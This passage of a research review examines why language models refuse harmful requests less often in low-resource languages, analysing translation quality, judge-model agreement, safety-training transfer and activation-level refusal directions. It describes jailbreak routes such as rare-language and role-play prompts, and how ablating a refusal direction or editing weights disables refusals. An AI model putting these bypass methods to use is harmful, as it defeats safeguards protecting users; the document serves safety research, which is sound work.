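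Translation errors may have mattered more for the English role-play jailbreak. When Deng and colleagues translated the jailbreak too, ChatGPT's unsafe rate fell by 22 points. Perhaps ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instructions, but Google Translate may also have mistranslated them. The jailbreak is a long passage with many rules for playing a character, so a translation program has more chances to make mistakes than it does with a one-sentence request. A human translation would help separate the two explanations.

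Aziz and colleagues used machine translation throughout, so they checked the translations by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. A program scored the similarity in meaning, with 100 as a perfect match. Harmful prompts averaged 95.1 in the high tier, 94.4 in the medium tier and 91.8 in the low tier. Translation was therefore slightly worse in the languages where the models refused least.

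Individual languages don't fit this explanation, though. Thai had a translation score of 90.3, lower than every low-tier language except Khmer, but the three models refused an average of 82% of harmful requests in Thai and 44% in the low tier. Sinhala scored 94.5, higher than Chinese at 93.6, yet the models refused 50% of harmful requests in Sinhala and 85% in Chinese. Among the six low-tier languages, Khmer had the lowest translation score and the highest average refusal rate.

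The check is imperfect because translating back into English can add errors or hide earlier ones, and a similarity score may barely change when one mistranslated word makes a request harmless. Aziz and colleagues also point out that the check doesn't measure whether the prompts sound natural or seem equally harmful in another culture. But errors large enough to explain a gap of almost 40 points between Thai and the low tier would probably have affected the scores more clearly.

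*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* measured how much harder each MultiJail prompt was to refuse in a given language than would be predicted from the difficulty of its English version and of the language overall. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases.

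These findings are compatible, because a few bad translations can produce large errors for individual prompts without changing the pattern across thousands of good ones. Deng and colleagues aimed for more than 97% of MultiJail's translations to pass a quality check, and a 3% failure rate would leave about 85 of the 2,835 prompts faulty. Some extreme cases had perfect translations, and the study suggests that in these a concept may have different associations in another language. It also found that the hardest prompts were concentrated in categories of physical harm, such as theft and weapons.

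The 1% figure applies only to prompts translated by people. Most of MultiJail's translations are good, so translation quality varies little and can't explain much. It could matter more in a set of machine-translated Hmong prompts.

If poor translation usually lowers unsafe rates, as *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* suggests for African languages, better translations would widen the gap in unsafe rates.

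### Errors by judge models

Judge models usually agree well with people, but most published figures combine several languages. Deng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for GPT-4 across 30 languages. Aziz and colleagues report 0.787 for GPT-4o-mini on 600 responses in their six low-tier languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports 0.80 to 0.83 for GPT-5.2 on 300 responses in ten languages.

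The differences between these figures don't show which judge is best. Deng and colleagues used three labels and Aziz and colleagues two, and kappa also depends on how common each label is:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the check by Aziz and colleagues, the judge and the human annotators agreed on 92.5% of responses. Because both labelled most responses as non-refusals, they would have agreed on 64.8% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.925 − 0.648) ÷ (1 − 0.648), or 0.787.

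The judge wrongly labelled 32 responses as refusals and missed 13 real ones. Aziz and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are probably too high, but this depends on how common refusals are. The annotators counted 473 non-refusals and only 127 refusals, so the judge had many more chances to make the first kind of mistake. It mislabelled 6.8% of non-refusals and 10.2% of refusals. With these error rates:

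measured refusal rate = 0.898 × true rate + 0.068 × (1 − true rate)

The average measured rate for harmful requests in the low tier, 43.9%, then implies a true rate of about 45%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. For harmless requests, a measured rate of 9.8% implies a true rate of about 4%. Errors of this size can't explain a 35-point drop in refusals between the medium and low tiers.

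The formula doesn't work in every case. Qwen's measured refusal rate for harmful requests in Amharic was 4.4%, which the formula converts to a true rate below zero. The judge must have mislabeled fewer answers as refusals there than its average error rate suggests.

The judge's agreement with the annotators also varied by language, from 97% in Swahili (kappa 0.925) to 88% in Burmese (0.630). With only 100 responses per language, some of this could be chance. The annotators didn't check any high- or medium-tier languages, so we can't tell from these results whether the judge was less accurate in low-tier ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* offers some evidence that judges do better in English, where it reports a mean kappa of 0.959. But its human evaluators relied on Google Translate for all languages except English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali, so some of the extra disagreement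 could come from translation errors.

Aziz and colleagues also relabelled the responses with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused, according to each judge. A dash means PolyGuard does not support the language.

| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
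| Japanese | 57.0 | 65.0 | 95.3 |
| Korean | 50.5 | 57.5 | 95.6 |
| Hindi | 67.0 | 71.9 | 84.3 |
| Khmer | 44.8 | 46.7 | – |
| Swahili | 38.6 | 40.3 | – |

Llama's refusal rates in Japanese and Korean were unusually low for such common languages when GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, but about as high as in English when PolyGuard did. Different definitions of refusal could explain this gap only if Llama gave many more borderline responses in Japanese and Korean than in English, where the two judges nearly agreed. Qwen3Guard mostly agreed with GPT-4o-mini, so PolyGuard may be wrong. Without human labels in these languages, it isn't clear whether Llama's safety training or the grading failed.

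The gap between the high and medium tiers also depends on the judge. In the four medium-tier languages that PolyGuard supports, Llama's average refusal rate was 16 points below its high-tier average according to GPT-4o-mini, but only 5 points according to PolyGuard. The much larger drop in the low tier is more reliable. For the four low-tier languages relabelled with Qwen3Guard, each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests was within four points of its original rate.

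Refusal rates for harmless requests depended more on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Qwen refused 41.4% of harmful and 11.6% of harmless requests in Sinhala, a difference of about 30 points. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the rates were 38.1% and 28.6%, a difference of less than 10 points. Whether Qwen could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Sinhala therefore depends partly on which judge is right.

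The length of a response can also affect grading. Aziz and colleagues let the models generate at most 128 tokens. In languages where each word takes many tokens, the judge sees much less text, and the response may be cut off before the model starts to comply or refuse. Human annotators reading the same shortened responses would not notice the problem. *ROK-FORTRESS* found that Korean responses were on average half as long as English ones, which could make them look less harmful to a judge that rewards detail. The pattern of results was the same when the judge only sorted responses into two classes, so length probably wasn't the main cause.

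Judge models that read rare languages directly may do worse than those that read English translations. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies of judge models rating the general quality of responses. In one, agreement with people was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In another, average agreement across languages was only about 0.3 on a version of kappa for several raters. Safety judges should do better, because spotting a refusal is easier than rating quality. The judge for ChatGPT's results on MultiJail read English translations, so translation errors could have affected those results, but the judge's ability to read Bengali could not.

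Grading errors could more easily create a small gap than a large one. If ChatGPT's true unsafe rate on MultiJail was the same in the low and high tiers, the judge would have had to mislabel about 11% of the low-tier responses that weren't unsafe as unsafe, while making almost no such mistakes in the high tier. That is a high error rate, though a single kappa for 30 languages can't rule it out. For grading errors to explain GPT-4's result in Zulu, human graders would have had to misgrade more than half of all responses, which is hard to believe.

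## Whether safety training creates the gap and can close it

If the mismatched generalization explanation is correct, the gap between common and rare languages should appear during safety training. A pretrained model has not learned to refuse in any language, so its conditional unsafe rate (the unsafe share of valid responses) should be about the same in English and Hausa. English safety training should then lower that rate much further in English than in Hausa. Adding refusals written in Hausa should close the gap.

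A simple formula describes the middle step:

fall in the Hausa rate = transfer × fall in the English rate

Transfer measures how fully refusals carry over from English to another language, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a pretrained model complies with 80% of harmful requests in both English and Hausa, and safety training lowers the English rate to 5%. With a transfer of 0.6, the Hausa rate falls by 45 points to 35%. Safety training has made the model safer in both languages but created a 30-point gap between them.

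A gap that grows during safety training is only weak evidence for mismatched generalization, because most of the rival explanations predict it too. If a model fails to detect that a Hausa request is harmful, or a judge model misclassifies Hausa refusals, the error has little effect on the measured gap until the model has learned to refuse.

The explanations differ more in the remedies they imply. If the model only lacks safety data in Hausa, adding some should help a lot. If it barely understands Hausa, more ordinary Hausa text should help more than extra refusal examples. If it can already refuse in any language, but requests in Hausa trigger refusal too weakly, a few examples may be enough, perhaps even in other languages.

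### Llama 2 before and after safety training

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compares a model before and after safety training. It first tests GPT-4 with AdvBench requests and the translation model NLLB-1.3B. The paper's "harmful rate", which is the conditional unsafe rate, was between 0% and 2% in nine high-resource languages and between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Maori. The low-resource rates average 30% in the paper's table, although its introduction gives 35%. About a quarter of the low-resource responses were invalid, so roughly 22% of all low-resource responses were unsafe.

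To compare a model before and after safety training, Shen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, which Meta released both as a pretrained base model and as a safety-trained chat model. They also used NLLB to translate HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences between responses, and trained the base model on it.

The table gives average rates in percent for five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

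| Version of Llama-2-7B | Conditional unsafe rate, high | Conditional unsafe rate, low | Gap (points) | Valid responses, high | Valid responses, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuned on English | 65.6 | 81.6 | 16.0 | 36.2 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Kamba | 74.8 | 81.0 | 6.2 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuned on all ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
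| Ten languages, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

The gap grew from 3.0 points in the base model to 21.4 in Meta's chat model, as mismatched generalization predicts. The conditional unsafe rate fell by 41.8 points in the high-resource languages and 23.4 in the low-resource ones, so the low-resource languages got a little over half the benefit. (The paper prints the high-resource fall as 44.8 points, apparently because it subtracted from the low-resource starting rate.)

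Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered, so the English-only run is a cleaner test. Training on English alone cut the English rate from 86% to 43% and left the low-resource average slightly higher than before. It also hardly helped in other common languages. The average for Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French fell only from 75.3% to 71.3%, and the French rate rose. Most of the new gap in this run was therefore between English and every other language.

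These rates also leave out most of the base model's responses, because only a third were valid in the high-resource languages and a quarter in the low-resource ones. Multiplying each language's conditional rate by its share of valid responses gives the ordinary unsafe rate. For the base model, that rate averages about 25% in the high-resource languages and 20% in the low-resource ones, compared with 32% and 21% for the chat model.

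By this measure, the low-resource languages were safer both before and after Meta's training. Refusals changed more, rising from about 8% to 58% of all responses in the high-resource languages but only from 5% to 16% in the low-resource ones. When the chat model did not refuse in a low-resource language, its response was usually invalid rather than harmful.

The results for the chat model also conflict with those from MultiJail. Deng and colleagues found that the same model complied with 0.6% of English requests, while Shen and colleagues report compliance in 30% of valid English responses. On MultiJail, the conditional unsafe rate was about 2.5% in both the high and low tiers, so there was no gap. The two studies used different requests, low-resource languages and grading instructions, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large disagreement in English, where translation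 plays no part. A widening gap in Llama 2 therefore needs confirmation from another test.

### Adding rare languages to the safety data

In the ten-language run, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate in low-resource languages from 80.4% to 70.6%, about half the improvement in high-resource languages. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 78.0%, barely below the base model's. Fine-tuning on Kamba alone did not help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute these failures to pretraining, arguing that the model had seen too little text in these languages.

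Their main evidence comes from the reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning so that training can push the language model towards higher scores. The reward model learns from pairs of responses by minimising this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one. The trained reward model chose the preferred response 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. The second figure is about chance, so the reward model gave reinforcement learning no useful signal in low-resource languages.

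However, reinforcement learning also failed in the high-resource languages. Starting from the fine-tuned model, it raised the rate from 57.4% by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and from 70.6% by 7.4 points in the low-resource ones. This suggests a problem with the method or its settings that had little to do with how rare a language was.

The results of the supervised runs are more encouraging for safety data than the paper's conclusion. Compared with fine-tuning on English alone, fine-tuning on all ten languages lowered the average by 11.0 points in the low-resource languages (from 81.6% to 70.6%) and by 12.5 points in the four high-resource languages other than English (from 71.3% to 58.8%). Translated safety data therefore helped almost as much in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. The ten-language run also had more training data in total, which may account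 for some of the improvement in both groups.

To test whether more pretraining would help, Shen and colleagues applied the same ten-language fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. Its conditional unsafe rates were 55.0% in the high-resource languages and 68.2% in the low-resource ones, each 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's. The extra pretraining may have made the model slightly safer, but the gap between the two groups of languages stayed at 13.2 points.

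Machine translation could also explain why safety data helped so little in languages such as Kamba. If NLLB translated the examples badly, the model was learning to refuse garbled requests, and the reward model was comparing responses that had lost much of their meaning. Shen and colleagues argue that balancing the amount of data across languages rules out data bias, but equal amounts don't guarantee equal quality. They trained only a small set of added weights, but that was probably not the problem, because updating the whole model gave nearly the same low-resource rate (70.0%).

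Llama-2-7B is also a poor model for this test. About 90% of its pretraining data was English, and most of its responses in the rare languages were invalid even after Meta's training. A model that barely understands Kamba can't show whether safety data would close the gap in a language it does understand.

### Fine-tuning a model that already refuses

With only 500 training pairs, Deng and colleagues got much better results with ChatGPT. From a few seed examples, ChatGPT generated 50 English requests with responses. About 15 of the requests were harmful, with responses explaining why they were inappropriate, and the rest were ordinary, with helpful answers. ChatGPT then translated all 50 pairs into the nine other MultiJail languages.

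After fine-tuning on these pairs, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate in the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%, or from about 289 unsafe answers to 112. The researchers did not report a run on the English pairs alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the translations.

In their closest comparison, they varied the proportion of harmful requests in the training data and tested each version on 270 prompts. The usefulness column gives average accuracy on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense. All figures are percentages.

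| Harmful requests in training data | Safe responses, request alone | Safe responses, with jailbreak | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| 30 | 93.0 | 34.0 | 41.4 |
| 70 | 95.3 | 69.0 | 40.8 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 83.7 | 35.3 |

For requests sent alone, the safety examples clearly helped, since fine-tuning on ordinary requests in ten languages did not make the model as safe. But they also made the model less useful. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because most of the safety examples were refusals with only a brief explanation.

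The table also casts doubt on their result for the role-play jailbreak. In the main test, fine-tuning with 30% harmful requests lowered the unsafe rate under the jailbreak from 80.92% to 60.00%. But in the smaller test, fine-tuning on this mixture produced no more safe responses under the jailbreak than fine-tuning with no harmful requests. Before any fine-tuning, only 17.6% of responses to the full set had been safe. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from fine-tuning on ordinary requests.

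Fifteen harmful requests can't teach a model all 18 kinds of safety problem in MultiJail. ChatGPT already refused almost everything in English, so the examples probably taught it to apply those refusals in more languages. The Llama 2 base model had almost no refusals to extend, which may be why much more training achieved less. If so, weak triggering of existing refusals would explain the gap between languages at least as well as a lack of safety data.

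### Two open models with different training

SeaLLM-v2, which had extra pretraining and fine-tuning in Southeast Asian languages, shows that a model can refuse reliably in a language that is rare on the web. On MultiJail, its unsafe rate was 4.44% in Thai and 30.48% in Swahili. Among valid responses, the rates were 4.5% and 85%. Thai has a much larger web share than Swahili, but Javanese is in the same low tier as Swahili, and its unsafe rate among valid responses was only 6.9%.

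Safety tuning may not be the only reason for SeaLLM-v2's better results in Javanese. Only 12% of its responses in Javanese were invalid, compared with 64% in Swahili, so the model was also much more capable in Javanese.

Vicuna, which had no safety tuning, had a conditional unsafe rate of 44.0% in the high tier and 75.3% in the low tier. This gap is contrary to mismatched generalization, which predicts similar rates across languages for a model without safety tuning.

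Chinese accounts for about half of this gap. Vicuna gave safe responses to 83% of the Chinese requests but 38% of the English ones. Without Chinese, the high tier's conditional rate is 60%, almost the same as in English. The low-tier rates are also uneven, at 93% in Bengali, 88% in Swahili and 51% in Javanese. If Vicuna learned refusals in only some languages from the ChatGPT and GPT-4 conversations in its training data, differences between languages can arise without deliberate safety training.

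### How far English safety training carries over

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that English training alone can make a model much less toxic in other languages. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. DPO makes the non-toxic continuation more probable relative to the toxic one, and it doesn't need a reward model, the component that failed in the Llama 2 experiment.

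They then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts designed to elicit toxic text, sampling 25 continuations of each. The probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The smaller effect in the larger models probably has to do with the training method, which changed less than 2% of their parameters.

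The benefit varied between languages. In mGPT, it was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining data of the 17. To see why, Li and colleagues measured how well mGPT matched sentences with their English translations. They compared the model's internal representations of the same 200 prompts in each language and counted a match as correct if, for example, the representation of a Hindi sentence was closest to that of its English translation. Languages with more correct matches had larger reductions in toxicity (r = 0.73), and this relationship accounted for about half the variation between languages.

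Pretraining can therefore affect safety even in a language with no safety data. A model pretrained on more Hindi text may represent Hindi sentences more like their English equivalents, so that English safety training carries over to them better.

Toxicity is an easier test than refusal, though, because a model can avoid toxic language without recognising or refusing a harmful request. The program that scored toxicity also doesn't support low-resource languages, so the study doesn't show how far the training would carry over to a language like Zulu.

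*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested refusals directly in 12 European languages. The researchers started with two Llama models in which other developers had disabled refusals by editing internal activations or weights. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals, with 2,889 examples per language. The table gives average unsafe rates in percent. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

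| Safety training | 8B model, high | 8B model, low | 70B model, high | 70B model, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal disabled | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12 languages | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Meta's original training | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

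The 70B model behaved as mismatched generalization predicts. With refusal disabled, the two groups had nearly equal unsafe rates. English-only training created a gap of almost 8 points, and training in all 12 languages reduced it to 0.6 points. The 12-language run used 12 times as many examples, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than the added languages.

The 8B model's results did not match the prediction. English-only training left fewer unsafe answers in the low-resource languages than training in all 12 languages did. The paper states that the 12-language data gave the lowest unsafe rates for both models, but in its own table the 12-language run has the highest overall average unsafe rate of the four runs for the 8B model.

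The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. English worked best, leaving an average unsafe rate of 2.5% across all 12 languages, compared with 20.8% after Latvian training. In seven of the 11 other languages, English training worked better than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the model gave unsafe answers to 6.16% of requests after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training. A lack of Latvian safety data therefore can't be the main reason for this model's unsafe answers in Latvian.

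English training also reduced the share of the 8B model's replies that were in the language of the prompt, by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Perhaps refusing in English was easier for the 8B model than refusing in Slovak. The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the prompt, which might explain why English training carried over less well to its low-resource group. A refusal in English still prevents harm, but it is less useful to someone who reads only Slovak.

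Both models had been through Meta's safety training before other developers disabled their refusals. The new training may have partly restored their earlier ability to refuse, so the results may overstate how well English examples teach a model that has never learned to refuse. The study's low-resource languages are also much more common online than Igbo or Kamba. Polish, for example, makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl.

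### Training in many languages

Developers can also train on far more than ten or twelve languages. Neuwinger and colleagues built a safety dataset in 44 languages and report that training on it made models more resistant to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so to make the data, the researchers first replaced the harmful phrases in each English request with labelled gaps. They then translated the resulting template and filled the gaps with phrases in the new language. They also filled the same gaps with harmless phrases to produce matching requests that a model should answer, which discouraged it from refusing everything that looked like a harmful request.

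Speakers of 11 languages checked the dataset and rated the prompts as natural. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some requests labeled harmless still seemed harmful to them, so a model trained on this data could learn to answer requests it should refuse.

Such wide coverage may be necessary. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data in high-resource languages contains useful knowledge, but that this knowledge doesn't reliably carry over to other languages without some training data in those languages. The European study's results for the 70B Llama model fit that finding, but its results for the 8B model don't, because the 8B model did well with English examples alone.

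### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies a language's share of pretraining data independently of its share of safety data, and no such experiment seems to have been published. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues called the effects of pretraining coverage and safety-data coverage "distinct, untested mechanisms" and said controlled comparisons were needed.

The simplest version would need four models. Researchers would pretrain one base model with very little Swahili and another with much more, keeping the tokenizer and the total amount of text the same. They would then make two copies of each base model and give one copy English safety data and the other a mixture of English and Swahili. The total number of safety examples would have to stay the same, since otherwise an improvement might come from having more data. The explanations predict different results:

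| Main cause of the gap | More Swahili safety data | More Swahili pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety data in Swahili | Large fall in unsafe answers | Little fall, or a rise as the model becomes better able to answer |
| Poor knowledge of Swahili | Little effect unless the model also has more pretraining data | Safety data becomes more effective |
| Weak transfer from English | Some fall, perhaps from only a few examples | Fewer unsafe answers even with English-only safety data |

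Adding one term to the earlier regression on pretraining share (P) and the amount of safety data (S) captures these outcomes:

log-odds of an unsafe answer = α + β × P + γ × S + δ × P × S

The new term, δ × P × S, lets the effect of safety data depend on how well the model knows the language. A study must vary both P and S to estimate δ. Shen and colleagues' explanation depends on δ, because they argue that safety data does little in a language the model hardly knows.

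Swahili might also be unusual, so the experiment should include a second language, such as Zulu, and swap the two languages' shares in another set of models. This would separate the effect of a language's share from the effects of its grammar or script. Researchers would also need to test several pretraining shares rather than two, because unsafe answers may first become more common and then less common as a model learns a language. They would have to report invalid responses separately, and use human translators so that translation quality didn't vary with the shares.

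The Llama 2 experiments come close to covering three of the four combinations of pretraining and safety data. In low-resource languages, the conditional unsafe rate was 81.6% for Llama 2 with English safety data, 70.6% for Llama 2 with ten-language safety data, and 68.2% for ALMA with ten-language safety data. The missing combination is ALMA with English safety data. Adding safety data lowered the rate more than adding pretraining data did, but this doesn't show that safety data matters more in general, because the experiments did not control how much text ALMA received in each language.

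Another rough comparison, between released models, suggests that broad pretraining may not be enough to make refusals carry over to other languages. Apertus had a much larger share of non-English text in its pretraining data than earlier models in the Olmo series. Yet Neuwinger and colleagues measured similar average unsafe rates on translated HarmBench requests, 13.0% for Apertus-70B and 13.7% for Olmo-3.1-32B. On a second set of requests, Apertus was less safe, at 14.2% against 10.7%. The two models also differ in size and post-training, so a weaker set of safety examples in Apertus could have hidden a benefit from its pretraining.

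## What happens inside a model that fails to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. Both failures produce the same response, so the rate of unsafe responses can't distinguish them.

Researchers tell the two apart by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. This requires full access to the model, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

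### Computing a harmfulness direction

A model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the harmfulness direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the point for the last token of each prompt at one layer, and average each group. They then subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of 1:

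direction = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

The harmfulness score of a new request is the projection of its activation onto this direction. Researchers compute it by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 4) and a harmless average of (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request with the activation (4, 3) scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The harmful average scores 6.2 and the harmless average 1.2, so the request's score is closer to that of the harmful average. The score measures only the activation's position along this direction.

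Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from ten high-resource languages together. To test whether refusals depend on it, they removed it from the activations at one layer at a time. At the most sensitive layer, refusals of harmful requests in those ten languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. The direction therefore affects refusal, at least in high-resource languages.

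### Harmful requests that score too low

They then scored requests in the other 13 languages along the same direction. In most languages the AUC (the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one) was above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. In some languages the AUC was high but the models refused very few requests. Activations in these languages therefore carry information about harm that often doesn't lead to a refusal.

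However, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in common languages. A toy example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores 6 or more, and every score is 3 points lower in a rare language than in English:

| Language | Scores of harmless requests | Scores of harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 of 4 |
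| Rare language | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 of 4 |

The AUC is 1 in both languages because, within each language, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. But the model refuses only one harmful request in the rare language. Lowering the threshold to 3 for that language would fix the problem, as would adding 3 to its scores. Adding 3 to the English scores as well would make the model refuse two harmless English requests.

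Real models probably have no such sharp threshold, but Aziz and colleagues tested the idea by adding increasing amounts of the harmfulness direction to activations. This restored many refusals in low-resource languages, and the lower tiers needed larger amounts to reach their highest refusal rate. This alone is weak evidence that the model had detected the harm, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The high AUCs are better evidence, since a model can't rank requests by harm without some information about it.

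That information may be crude. The harmful requests came from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so the two groups differ in subject and style as well as harm. A request could get a high score because it mentions a weapon, even if it asks for nothing dangerous. This would help explain how the models separated the groups so well in languages where they performed close to chance on a multiple-choice exam. A stricter test would use harmless requests with the same subjects and wording as the harmful ones, like those in the safety dataset of Neuwinger and colleagues.

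### Recalibrating the signal

If the scores are informative but too low, a few examples in each language should be enough to correct them. Aziz and colleagues first used the direction as a simple classifier, setting a threshold for each language and labeling requests that scored above it as harmful. One or two examples each of harmful and harmless requests often improved its accuracy. With so few examples, keeping the direction from common languages and adjusting the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the rare language.

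The repair uses a slightly larger classifier, based on ten directions rather than one. The repair adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes that direction when the label is harmless. The model's weights stay the same.

The second to fourth columns below give the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. The last two columns describe the version calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language.

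| Model | Unmodified | Calibrated on common languages only | With 32 examples per class | Harmful requests still not refused (%) | Share of these the classifier missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 37.3 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 | 32.8 | – |

The average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 34.0 to 54.5 points. Most of this came from more refusals of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. An earlier steering method, adapted to use the same examples, averaged 33.6 points, no better than the unmodified models. The gain therefore depended on using the classifier to decide when to intervene, as well as on changing the activations.

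For Qwen and Gemma, calibration on common languages alone gave most of the improvement. For Llama, it made the difference smaller, and only examples from the rare languages helped. Calibration also carried over between rare languages better in Gemma than in Llama. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one rare language was almost as accurate on the others (F1 of 0.908, against 0.912 on the language itself, where 1 is perfect). In Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628. Gemma seems to need much the same correction in all six languages, while Llama's errors are more specific to each one.

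The remaining failures also have different causes. In Gemma, the classifier labelled nearly all the unrefused requests harmless, so better detection would fix most of them. In about two thirds of Qwen's failures, the classifier labelled the request harmful and the method strengthened the signal, but the model still didn't refuse. This happened most often in Amharic, for 52% of all harmful requests.

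Some of these failures to refuse may have been garbled responses rather than unsafe answers. A model that can barely write Amharic may not produce a recognisable refusal, even if its internal refusal signal is strong.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

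Researchers compared the model's internal representations of requests at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled requests the model accepts. So the first position mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second mainly reflects whether the model will refuse it.

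Zhao's group also tested the two directions by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction left it at no. This is direct evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Certain jailbreaks worked by weakening the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact.

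Zhao and colleagues did not compare languages, but their results affect how to interpret the "harmfulness score" of Aziz and colleagues, which comes from activations at the final token. If that is the last formatting token, the score may largely measure how close the model is to refusing. A low score for a Swahili request would then mean that the refusal signal is weak, but it would not show whether the model represented the request as harmful a few tokens earlier. Repeating the analysis at the end of the request would help show where the signal weakens.

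### Whether all languages share one direction

The repair applies a direction computed from common languages to rare ones, so it relies on the languages sharing a refusal mechanism. The main evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They calculated the direction the same way, called it a refusal direction, and tested it in 14 languages. Strengthening the English direction cut Gemma's compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most of them. Directions computed from German and Thai worked about as well, and removing a direction taken from any one of several languages eliminated most refusals in all the others.

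They also compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities were consistently high. However, before computing each direction, they discarded harmful requests that the model showed no sign of refusing. The result therefore shows that refusals work similarly across languages when they happen, but it is weaker evidence about the requests that the model answers.

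Yoruba was the exception. Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English. In Gemma, strengthening the English direction reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for languages with very little data.

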